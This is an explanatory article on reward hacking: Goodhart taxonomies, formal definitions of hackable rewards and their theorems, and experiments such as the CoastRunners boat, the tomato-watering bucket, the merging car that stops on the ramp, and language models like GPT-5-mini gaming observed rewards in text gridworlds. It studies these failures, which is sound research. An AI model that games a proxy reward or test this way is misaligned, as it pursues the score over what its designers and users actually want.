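# Reward hacking and reward misspecification: formal definitions and experiments

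## Rewards as proxies, and four ways a proxy can fail

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries out actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more reward. Designers choose the reward to stand for something they want, such as a finished race or a helpful answer, but the match is rarely exact. Reward hacking occurs when the agent collects a lot of reward while doing badly at what the designers wanted. Some researchers call it reward gaming, specification gaming or overoptimisation. It is related to Goodhart's law, an older observation about economic targets.

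OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course but earn nothing directly for finishing it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track.

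### Policies, returns and visit counts

The standard model of such a task has a set of states (where the boat is, which targets are standing), a set of actions, probabilities for the next state, and a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts it. The return J(π) is the expected sum of rewards under π. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, so later rewards count for less.

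Visit counts d(s, a) record how often, with the same discounting, π takes action a in state s. Grouping together all the moments at which the same action occurs in the same state gives an identity that later arguments use:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · d(s, a), summed over all states s and actions a.

The policy and the environment determine the visit counts, and the reward supplies the weights. The true reward, which scores behaviour as the designer values it, and the proxy reward, which the agent trains on, are two sets of weights on the same counts.

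*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small boat race that shows this. The agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile clockwise, but the hidden true reward is net clockwise motion over 100 steps. An agent that repeatedly steps onto one arrow tile and back off makes 50 rewarded entries. Ignoring discounting and a fixed penalty per step, its proxy return is 150, the same as for an agent that laps the track. Its true return is 0 because its clockwise and anticlockwise steps cancel.

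### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". The more familiar wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came two decades later. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that the remark covers several different failures. In its model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and rules out every state of the world in which M falls below some threshold. Raising the threshold increases the optimisation pressure, and a Goodhart effect occurs when this pressure makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse. The paper describes four mechanisms by which this happens, which Garrabrant first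 set out in a post titled *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

Noise alone is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. Suppose that M = G + noise, where G and the noise are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If a candidate scores 4, the expected value of G is 2, because the two parts have the same distribution and so contribute equally on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, when both means are zero, the expected value of G is the score multiplied by G's share of the total variance. If the noise had variance 3, G's share would be one quarter, and a score of 4 would imply an expected G of 1.

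Expecting a goal value of 4 is too optimistic, but the candidate is still the one to pick. A rival who scores 3 has an expected goal value of 1.5, and the higher scorer has the higher goal value about 69 percent of the time.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided". Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reply in effect that it can. A Bayes estimate removes the predictable disappointment by pulling each score towards typical values before anyone relies on it. The two claims concern different losses. Shrinking the 4 to a 2 makes the forecast correct on average, but the candidates stay in the same order, so the same one wins. In the example above, the winner's value of G averages about 71 percent of what a regulator who could see G directly would have obtained, and no correction recovers the rest, because the score does not contain the information needed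 to find a better candidate.

Sometimes the correction does change the choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe a goal with variance 1 and an error of either +10 or −10 at even odds. A score of 9 then almost certainly means a goal of −1, while a score of −8 means a goal of 2, so a Bayesian regulator does better by choosing the lower score. They note that this works only if the regulator can carry out the calculation, which is often intractable, and has a prior that includes the process that really generates the errors. A good model of the noise can let the regulator anticipate how far the goal will fall short of the score, but it usually cannot prevent all of the loss that the noise causes.

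Extremal Goodhart concerns regions where nobody has checked the metric, and Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two kinds. Under model insufficiency, the regulator has fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases. Suppose that G = x − x²/100 and that the regulator has only seen values of x between 0 and 10, where the second term never exceeds 1. The metric M = x looks excellent in that range. Pushing x to 50 raises G to 25, but G falls to 0 at x = 100 and to −200 at x = 200, while M keeps rising. Under a change of regime, the rule is correct where the regulator learned it, but a different rule holds past some boundary. In their simple model, G equals M plus one constant below the boundary and M plus another constant above it. One of their examples is an instrument that reads low in winds beyond its design limit, so the relationship between measured wind and damage changes at that limit. A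 closer fit to ordinary data could in principle expose the first kind of error, but not the second.

Both of these mechanisms operate when the regulator merely selects among states. Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator intervenes, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three points of intervention:

- **A shared cause of goal and metric.** A teacher drills general test-taking skills because they raise results on two correlated tests. With that cause fixed at a high level, only the separate error terms still link the tests, and one score now reveals less about the other.
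- **An intermediary between goal and metric.** The goal affects X and X affects the metric. The regulator sets X by hand, and goal and metric become independent. The metric may rise while the goal stays where it was.
- **The metric itself.** A teacher alters the grades.

All of this can happen even if the regulator understands the system. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a way to recognise a causal failure, which disappears if one samples worlds where the proxy happens to be high instead of acting to make it high.

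Adversarial Goodhart involves a second actor, the agent, with its own goal. In the misalignment case, the agent knows which metric the regulator will select on and makes its own selection first. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator uses the metric M = G + X, where X is noise, and the agent favours states in which the product of its own goal and X is high. If X averages zero, that product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal across all states. But the regulator then keeps the states with high M, where X tends to be positive, and among those the agent's earlier selection favours its own goal. The other case is the cobra effect, named after a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Here the regulator creates the incentive, so the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. The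 agent then raises the metric through a cause that the regulator overlooked or assumed was constant.

### Why the tail of the error matters

In the normal example above, harder selection on M always improves G, but by less than the score suggests. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that this depends on the tail of the error, or how quickly large errors become rare. They write M = G + ξ, where the error ξ is independent of G, keep only the top fraction of candidates by M, and let that fraction shrink. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between M and G among the remaining candidates goes to zero, which makes further optimisation useless, and strong if the correlation turns negative, which makes it harmful.

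Whether a stricter threshold keeps raising the average goal of the candidates who pass depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose the goal G lies between 0 and 1, and compare the best possible candidate (G = 1) with the worst (G = 0). To pass a threshold m, the best needs an error of at least m − 1 and the worst an error of at least m. With standard normal errors, the best candidate is about 7 times as likely to pass at m = 2 and about 110 times as likely at m = 5, so the average goal keeps rising with the threshold. With exponential errors, the ratio is the same at every threshold, and the average goal levels off. With power-law errors, whose chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^−2.5, the ratio is 5.7 at m = 2, 1.27 at m = 11 and 1.03 at m = 101. By then, candidates pass almost entirely because of their errors, and their average goal is close to that of the whole population.

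El-Mhamdi and Hoang find this pattern when the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law. The expected goal rises, then drops sharply, and finally returns to its unoptimised average. If the goal also has a power-law tail, the result depends on which tail is thicker. When the goal's tail is thicker, M remains an excellent measure even at the extreme. They also give a rough rule for how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. A correlation of 0.9 between metric and goal supports keeping about the top half of candidates, and a correlation of 0.99 supports keeping the top 14 percent. Safely selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

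This damage is limited if the error is independent of the goal. A higher goal value can then only help a candidate pass the threshold, so selection cannot push the average goal value below where it began. The average can fall below that point only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct such a case, in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has its thickest tail where the goal value is lowest. Maximising M then drives the expected goal value to minus infinity.

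*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines dependence between goal and error. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still grows without limit as the threshold rises, though dependence changes how fast. In the second case, the goal is exponentially distributed and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. Selection on M then pushes the goal to zero, its minimum. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, contrary to the expectation that heavier tails are always worse. Because this is a single constructed example, it refutes that expectation but doesn't establish a general rule to replace it.

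The two papers use the words "weak" and "strong" differently, as the table shows.

| Error | The goal under ever harder selection | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising while the correlation fades | Very weak | Benign |
| Exponential, independent of a bounded goal | Levels off below its maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Power law, independent of a bounded goal | Rises, then returns to its starting average | Strong | Weak |
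| Heavy-tailed, dependent on the goal | Can fall to its minimum | Infinite, if the goal has no lower bound | Strong |

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained small proxy reward models on preferences from a 70-billion-parameter model, which served as the true reward. The achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of either the distance the policy could move from its starting point or the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, whichever was smaller. Choosing among independent normal scores with noisy feedback gives the same law. This suggests that learned rewards belong in the milder rows of the table, at least in this setup, although a good fit to the gain is not a measurement of the error's tail.

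### The mechanisms in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the designer corresponds to the taxonomy's regulator, the trained policy to the agent, the true return to the goal, and the proxy return to the metric. In the cobra model, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the metric. A freshly initialised policy has no old goal, so its new goal is just the proxy return. Every training run that starts from such a policy therefore fits the cobra model from the start, whether or not anything goes wrong. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that objection seems fair here. Gao and colleagues use the term in a narrower sense, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy.

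The tomato-watering grid of Leike and colleagues shows how hard the sorting can be. An agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step. The proxy reward is the number of plants that look watered to the agent. In one cell, a bucket covers the agent's head and makes every plant look watered. If all the plants start wet and the agent stays in that cell, about half will be dry after 23 steps and about 95 percent after 100, while the proxy reward stays at its maximum.

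This failure looks causal. The state of the plants determines what the agent sees, which determines the reward, and the bucket changes what the agent sees without changing the plants. This is an intervention on the metric if the agent's view counts as part of the metric, and on an intermediary otherwise. The failure is also extremal, by change of regime, because the plants' appearance matches their actual state when the agent is away from the bucket but is unrelated to it when the agent is in the bucket cell. Finally, it is a cobra effect, because the agent raises the reward through a cause the designer did not account for.

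Garrabrant's test does not settle the matter either, because its result depends on how one samples the situations in which all the plants look watered. If the sample comes from agents that sometimes wander into the bucket cell, many of the plants will only look watered, and the failure will occur without any deliberate intervention. The failure disappears if the agents never enter that cell. Demski and Garrabrant have the same difficulty classifying agents that seize control of their own reward signal, and leave open whether this failure is extremal, causal or a fifth type.

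Current systems still exploit the observed reward in these grids. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested language models on text versions of them, without any training on the task. On the tomato grid GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, collected an observed reward of 13.26 but a hidden true score of 3.41. In the boat race it settled into stepping back and forth between two cells, and continued after noting the oscillation in its written reasoning. The prompts did not state the objective, which may partly explain this behavior. Telling another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps raised its true score in the boat race from −9.06 to 21.96, but a reasoning version of the same model reached 48.42 without that instruction. Training smaller models directly on the observed reward widened the gap between observed and hidden scores.

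When the reward is learned, the mechanism of failure has to be inferred from the shape of a curve. Gao and colleagues optimised language models against proxy reward models, using a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold score rose and then fell. When the policy picks the best of n answers, the gold score follows d(α − βd), where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. They attribute the shortfall in the first term, αd, to regressional Goodhart. They attribute the second term, −βd², which bends the curve downwards, mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves towards answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They expected causal effects to look much like regressional ones, and expected no adversarial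 effects from models of that strength.

The argument is partly by elimination. Normally distributed or bounded noise cannot make the gold score fall, so something else must have caused the drop. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also cause it, a possibility El-Mhamdi and Hoang later worked out.

Distinguishing these failures matters because they have different remedies. More accurate measurement helps against regressional effects. For extremal ones, Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilization, which draws at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of options instead of taking the top-ranked one. Suppose that one trusted policy in a thousand uses the bucket, and that these policies all rank at the top. A draw from the top 1 percent then picks a bucket policy one time in ten, whereas outright maximisation would pick one every time. For the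 causal reading, a better remedy is to let the agent learn the value of a state from feedback given in other states, so that it need not rely on a corrupted state's feedback about itself.

The taxonomy contains no test for whether a particular proxy is safe to optimise, which is what a designer would most like to know before training. Its simple models take the relationship between goal and metric as given, and applying the tail results requires knowing the distribution of errors in regions that ordinary data seldom cover. For example, an audit of the tomato reward would find perfect agreement between the proxy and the true reward if it never entered the bucket cell. A test would have to compare the two reward functions across all the policies the agent might adopt, and the formal definition of hackability starts from that comparison.

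## The formal definition of a hackable reward, and what it rules out

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022; the conference version is titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*). They wanted to know when a proxy is safe to optimise, and started with the simpler question of whether the proxy return could ever rise while the true return fell. They assumed nothing about which policies training would pass through, because deep reinforcement learning is hard to predict and often settles on suboptimal policies.

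Fix an environment and a set of policies Π. Two reward functions R1 and R2, with returns J1 and J2, are hackable on Π if it contains two policies π and π′ such that

J1(π′) > J1(π) and J2(π) > J2(π′).

If R1 is the proxy and R2 the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If Π contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. Only a strict reversal counts, so an unhackable proxy may still give the same return to two policies that differ in true return, or different returns to two policies that have the same true return.

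Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. Equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so neither can produce a reversal. The open question was whether any other unhackable pairs are useful. One candidate is a reward paired with its simplification, which keeps every tie in the original, reverses no ordering and adds at least one new tie.

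### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that chooses which rooms of a house to clean. Its return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. Rewards are listed here in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

| True reward | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | No | The kitchen is worth no more than either room that the proxy counts |
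| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Yes | The attic alone beats bedroom plus kitchen on the proxy (1 to 0) but loses on the true reward (1 to 2) |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | No | Cleaning more rooms is always worth more, even for attic plus bedroom against the kitchen (2.5 to 2) |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Yes | Attic plus bedroom beats the kitchen on the proxy (2 to 1) but loses on the true reward (2.5 to 3) |

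The first two proxies leave rooms out, and the last two ignore how much the rooms differ in importance. Either kind of proxy can be safe or unsafe, depending on the reward values. Only the proxy in the third row is a simplification. The proxy in the first row is unhackable, but it is not a simplification because it gives different rewards to the attic and the kitchen, which have the same true reward.

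### Why no useful proxy is safe across all policies

The safe rows are safe only if the robot either always or never cleans a given room. Suppose it can also choose at random, and that the true reward is [1, 1, 1] and the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. If it cleans only the attic, with probability 0.5, its expected return is 0.5 under both rewards. If it always cleans only the kitchen, its proxy return is 0 and its true return is 1. The pair is now hackable, because switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

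Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues shows that this always happens. If a policy set contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on it must be equivalent. A set of policies is open if every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities of a policy in it gives another policy in the set. The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Return is linear in visit counts, so a given change in the visit counts always changes a reward's return by the same amount, wherever it starts.
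2. If a policy takes every action with positive probability, one can recover it from its visit counts by dividing the count for each action by the total for that state. Small changes in visit counts therefore correspond to small changes in policy. Starting from a policy in the open set, a small enough step in any direction that the environment allows leads to another policy in the set.
3. Suppose that some steps leave J1 unchanged but not J2. Then there is also a step that raises J1 and lowers J2, and the pair is hackable. The only way to avoid this is for both returns to stay constant along exactly the same directions and to rise together along the others. By linearity, the two rewards then agree on the whole policy set.

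For the robot, one such step is to clean the attic 1 percentage point less often and the kitchen 2 points more often. This lowers the proxy return by 0.01 and raises the true return by 0.01 from any starting point where the probabilities leave room for the change.

The result depends on this linear structure. In a later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse notes that ordinary functions can be unhackable without being equivalent. For example, a function that is flat below zero and rises above it never reverses the order given by a function that rises everywhere.

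Corollary 2 shows that a designer cannot escape this result by ignoring bad or erratic policies. The result still holds if we consider only policies whose return is within some ε of the maximum, or only policies that take one action in each state with probability at least δ, for any δ below 1, because both sets contain open sets. Suppose that under one policy the robot cleans the attic on 99 percent of days, the bedroom on 99 percent and the kitchen on 1 percent, and that under a second policy these figures are 98, 99 and 3 percent. If the robot decides on each room independently, it cleans exactly the attic and bedroom on more than 94 percent of days under either policy. Both policies also come within 0.03 of the maximum proxy return of 2. Moving from the second policy to the first raises the proxy return from 1.97 to 1.98 but lowers the true return from 2.00 to 1.99.

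That loss is tiny, but a policy with a near-optimal proxy return can also lose a lot of true return. A robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom and never the kitchen has a proxy return of 2 and a true return of 2. If it skipped the attic 1 percent of the time and always cleaned the kitchen, its proxy return would be 1.99 and its true return 2.99. According to Skalse's summary, the theorem also covers the set of policies close to a given base policy, so keeping an agent near a trusted policy does not by itself make the proxy unhackable.

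### Finite policy sets and a correction

Theorem 1 does not apply to finite sets of policies, such as the robot's eight non-random policies. Theorem 2 covers these, and its result is more hopeful. As Skalse and colleagues stated it, if a finite set contains at least two policies with different visit counts, then for any R1 there is a non-trivial R2 that is unhackable with R1 but not equivalent to it.

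The proof gradually turns R1 into −R1, which reverses every strict ordering. Returns change continuously, so two policies must tie before they can swap places. R2 is the reward at the first new tie. Geometrically, the reward's contour lines rotate until two policies lie on the same one. In the robot example, lowering the kitchen's reward from 2 in [1, 1.5, 2] preserves the order of the eight room sets until that reward reaches 1.5, where the kitchen ties with the bedroom. The reward [1, 1.5, 1.5] is therefore unhackable with respect to the original. At 1.4, the order of those two rooms has reversed, so the two rewards are hackable.

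This is little help to a designer because the construction starts from the true reward, which the designer usually does not have. Skalse also concedes in the summary that the construction may produce only a slightly perturbed copy of that reward.

Theorem 3 gives the condition for a non-trivial simplification to exist. A simplification must preserve the existing ties, so it has to stay constant along every direction that separates two tied policies in visit counts. The policies must also differ along at least two further directions, independent of those and of each other. If there is only one, the reward can only be rescaled, reversed or made trivial. The true reward [1, 1, 1] has this problem. A simplification would have to keep all three rooms tied, so if each room has its own fixed reward, the only candidates have the form [c, c, c].

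Skalse and colleagues also work through an environment with two states, in which each action simply selects the next state. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: always go to state 0, always go to state 1, stay put, or switch every time. Of the 24 strict orderings of these policies, only 12 come from some reward function. The visit counts explain why, because they imply that for every reward

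J(go to 0) + J(go to 1) = 1.5 · J(stay) + 0.5 · J(switch).

For example, no reward can rank both staying and switching above the other two policies. In each of the 12 possible orderings, exactly two of the six pairs of policies can tie without making the reward trivial. If three policies tie, the fourth must tie with them.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected Theorem 2 by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. Without this condition, the theorem fails for two policies. A reward that gives both the same return is trivial. Any other reward either orders them as R1 does, which makes it equivalent to R1, or reverses that order, which makes the two rewards hackable. With three policies whose visit counts do not lie on one line, a reward can give two of them the same return and the third a different one.

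The paper calls this a minor oversight and proves the corrected theorem in its Appendix C. The appendix does not discuss Corollary 3 of Skalse and colleagues, which needs the same correction. That corollary states that a non-trivial simplification exists for any finite set of two or more policies with different returns. This fails for exactly two policies, because the only way to simplify the reward is to give both the same return, which makes the reward trivial.

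The cause is a counting error in Theorem 3. The printed version counts independent visit-count vectors, while the description above counts the independent differences between them, of which there is always one fewer. In the two-state example, the printed version would imply that a further simplification is possible after one pair of policies has tied, which the paper's enumeration rules out.

### From wrong rewards to wrong world models

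Many agents plan with a world model, a learned approximation of how the environment responds to their actions. Errors in this model can also lead an agent to choose a bad policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts the definition to this case by fixing the reward and varying the transition probabilities. Two transition models are exploitable if some policy π has a higher return than another policy π′ under one model and a lower return under the other.

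The proof of Theorem 1 does not carry over directly, because return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof uses how each return changes with the policy's action probabilities. If the directions of steepest increase for the two returns differ at some policy, a small step can raise one return and lower the other. If the directions coincide throughout an open set, the two returns must rank all policies the same way, because each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so its values on a small region determine its values everywhere. Any two transition models that are neither trivial nor equivalent are therefore exploitable on a policy set that contains an open set. The argument also covers wrong rewards and gives a second proof of Theorem 1.

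The guarantee for finite sets has no such counterpart. The paper's counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, another earns nothing, and the third earns a reward in only one of the states. With γ = 0.9, their returns are 10, 0 and something between 0.5 and 9.5, whatever the transition probabilities. All transition models therefore rank the three policies identically, so any unexploitable pair of models is also equivalent. This disproves the general guarantee, but the case is hardly dangerous, because no error in the world model could mislead the agent about which policy is better. The paper leaves open which finite sets allow a pair that is unexploitable but not equivalent.

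It also gives a positive result for a weaker definition, which counts a disagreement only if both models favour their preferred policy by more than ε. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the two models' next-state probabilities differ by at most δ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. No disagreement larger than ε can occur if this horizon is at most

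H = ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11. Reducing the model error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, raises H only to 101.

### The argument against narrow task rewards

Skalse and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from Theorem 1. People often hope to give an agent a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, without having to specify everything else they care about. The argument against this can be set out as follows:

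1. The designer's broad values define a true reward, and the narrow task defines a proxy.
2. Neither reward is trivial, and they do not rank all policies in the same order, because the task reward leaves out most of what the designer values.
3. The policies available to the agent include an open set.
4. By Theorem 1, the two rewards are hackable.
5. A task reward must therefore encode the designer's broad values or risk being hacked.

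The authors acknowledge that the first premise is contested, since some scholars doubt that a reward function can express human values at all. If one accepts the premises, hackability follows. They go further and say that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating the policy before deployment, and suggest alternatives such as imitation learning and quantilization. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions, because their definition is "arguably too strict".

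The definition is symmetric, so a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return counts as evidence of hackability even if training would never find it. For example, a policy that solves climate change instead of washing dishes could count, although an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover it. Simple policies with low proxy and high true returns are more worrying. An agent may learn them early, and designers may then trust the proxy before further optimisation makes the true return fall. Restricting the definition to policy changes that increase the proxy return does not remove the symmetry, because every hackable pair of reward functions already allows a change that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

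The definition also counts harmless reversals, such as the loss of 0.01 in the robot example. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring differences in true return below some threshold, or weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. A hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. How often agents find the bad policies is an empirical question, which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied in the same year.

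Later theory strengthens the objection about harmless reversals. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient, the standard family of methods for adjusting a policy step by step towards higher expected reward. Suppose a bad, a mediocre and an excellent answer have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, while the proxy gives 0, 0 and 1. The pair is hackable, because always giving the mediocre answer has a higher true return but a lower proxy return than giving the excellent answer 10 percent of the time and the bad one otherwise. Yet Shang and colleagues proved that this kind of error can speed up learning. If the mediocre answer starts out more likely than the excellent one, training on the true reward can stall around the mediocre answer for an arbitrarily long time, and a low proxy reward for that answer steers the policy away from it.

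They also proved that errors on sufficiently improbable answers have little effect over a given length of training. Their proofs show that the harm from an error depends on the initial policy and the learning algorithm, neither of which appears in the definition of hackability. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients, so they do not show how common helpful errors are in practice.

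### Making the definition usable

One less strict definition considers only the policy that maximises the proxy. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Multi-Reward Hacking* for language models trained on a combination of several rewards. They say hacking occurs if, for every policy that maximises the combined reward, some other policy has a lower combined return but a higher true return. Suppose a model can give either a short answer that is never correct or a long one that is correct 90 percent of the time. If correctness and brevity each earn 1 point, the short answer scores 1 and the long one averages 0.9, so the combined reward favours an answer that is always wrong.

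In one experiment, when the language model Qwen3-4B was trained on the sum of the two rewards, it scored 0.220 on a measure of whether any of four attempts was correct. It scored 0.581 when brevity earned credit only for correct answers. This definition removes the symmetry between proxy and true reward, but it still compares the proxy's best policy with every possible alternative, so the dishwashing agent would still count as hacking because it had not solved climate change.

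Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, narrowed the comparison to two policies, the one that maximises the current proxy and a reference policy that the designer supplies. Their method repeatedly trains an agent, collects preferences between its behaviour and that of the reference policy, and learns a correction to the proxy. They proved that once the trained policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward. The corrected proxy and the true reward are then unhackable on that two-policy set. The proof assumes noiseless preferences that cover every pair of trajectories from the two policies.

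With only two policies, unhackability reduces to a single comparison, which a designer may be able to check. But it then guarantees nothing about any other policy that further training might produce. In a simulated insulin-dosing task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that training longer on the repaired reward eventually lowered the true return.

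## Experiments on reward hacking as agents become more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents would do worse on the true reward when trained on a deliberately misspecified proxy.

Capability here means the range of policies an agent can effectively search. The experiments varied it mainly through the size of the agent's neural networks, changing the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. In single environments, they also varied the number of training steps, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

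### Four environments and nine proxies

In the traffic environment, the agent controls a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, either where a ramp joins a highway or at a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to one. In the COVID environment, the agent raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing rules for a simulated population based on data from Austin, Texas. The agent sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the glucose environment, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth environment is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

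Pan and colleagues sorted their proxies by three kinds of error. A misweighted proxy includes everything the designer cares about but gets the relative importance wrong. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average velocity instead of commute time to measure congestion. A proxy with a scope error measures the right quantity over too small an area or period, as when a city monitors only its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

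| Environment | Error in the proxy | Type | Does true reward fall as networks grow? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses velocity instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors velocity only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
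| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell sharply at some network size and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. They chose the proxies themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often proxies fail in practice. They also identified the transitions from plots, without a statistical test, so what counts as sharp is partly a matter of judgment.

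The table covers only network size. When agents trained for longer in Riverraid on the proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement, both rewards rose at first, but then the true reward fell while the proxy reward kept rising. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward roughly constant. More random testing in the COVID simulation had a similar but weaker effect. These last two results are harder to explain by the agent optimizing the proxy more strongly, since the proxy reward barely changed.

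### Why larger networks stop the merging car

The clearest phase transition occurs in the task where a car merges from a ramp onto a highway. The designer wants short commutes and little acceleration, and the proxy replaces commute time with the average velocity of all cars. Faster cars normally arrive sooner, so this substitution looks harmless. The agent controls the merging car's acceleration and observes the position and speed of that car and the cars directly ahead of and behind it.

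Simulated drivers go as fast as they can but brake when they get too close to the car in front, so each merging car slows the traffic behind it. Small networks learn to merge despite this slight slowdown. Larger networks stop the car on the ramp. This raises the average velocity because far more cars are on the highway than on the ramp, but it leaves the stopped car's passengers stuck.

Mean velocity can rise while the mean commute gets worse, because a stopped car can reduce the mean velocity only by its own share but can add any amount of time to the mean commute. Suppose 20 cars must each travel 2 kilometres. If one of them merges and all 20 average 20 metres per second, the mean commute is 100 seconds. If that car stops instead and the other 19 speed up to 22 metres per second, the mean velocity rises to 20.9. The 19 drivers save about 9 seconds each, or 173 seconds in total, so the mean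 commute gets worse once the stopped car is more than 173 seconds late.

The COVID and glucose failures look less like exploits. When the proxy ignores political cost, larger networks tighten restrictions earlier. This keeps both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the public has to accept strict rules before seeing signs of an outbreak. In the glucose case, larger networks lower the patient's health risk by giving more insulin, while the true reward is the expected cost to a patient with little money. At the prices Pan and colleagues use, an emergency visit ($1,350) costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin ($0.32 each). The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, so they used more than 4,200 extra units for each visit avoided. A richer patient might still prefer that treatment. In both cases the agent did well on what the proxy measured, and whether its behavior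 counts as a failure depends on how much weight the designer gives to what the proxy left out.

In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the game score. Larger networks shot less, but they flew better, survived much longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. Some agents, however, found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, where it can survive without shooting.

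### Hacking despite a positive correlation

Pan and colleagues found that hacking can occur even when the proxy reward is positively correlated with the true reward. They took two saved versions of an agent, one from the first 1 percent of training and the one that achieved the highest proxy reward. They ran each version 30 times and calculated the correlation between the two rewards across the runs. The correlation was lower for the trained version, but it was positive in most cases, including some where hacking occurred.

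The merging car, the paper's leading example, was the only one of the four settings checked in which the correlation was negative. Strongly correlated pairs showed no hacking and negatively correlated pairs showed the most, so the correlation was somewhat informative about the risk of hacking.

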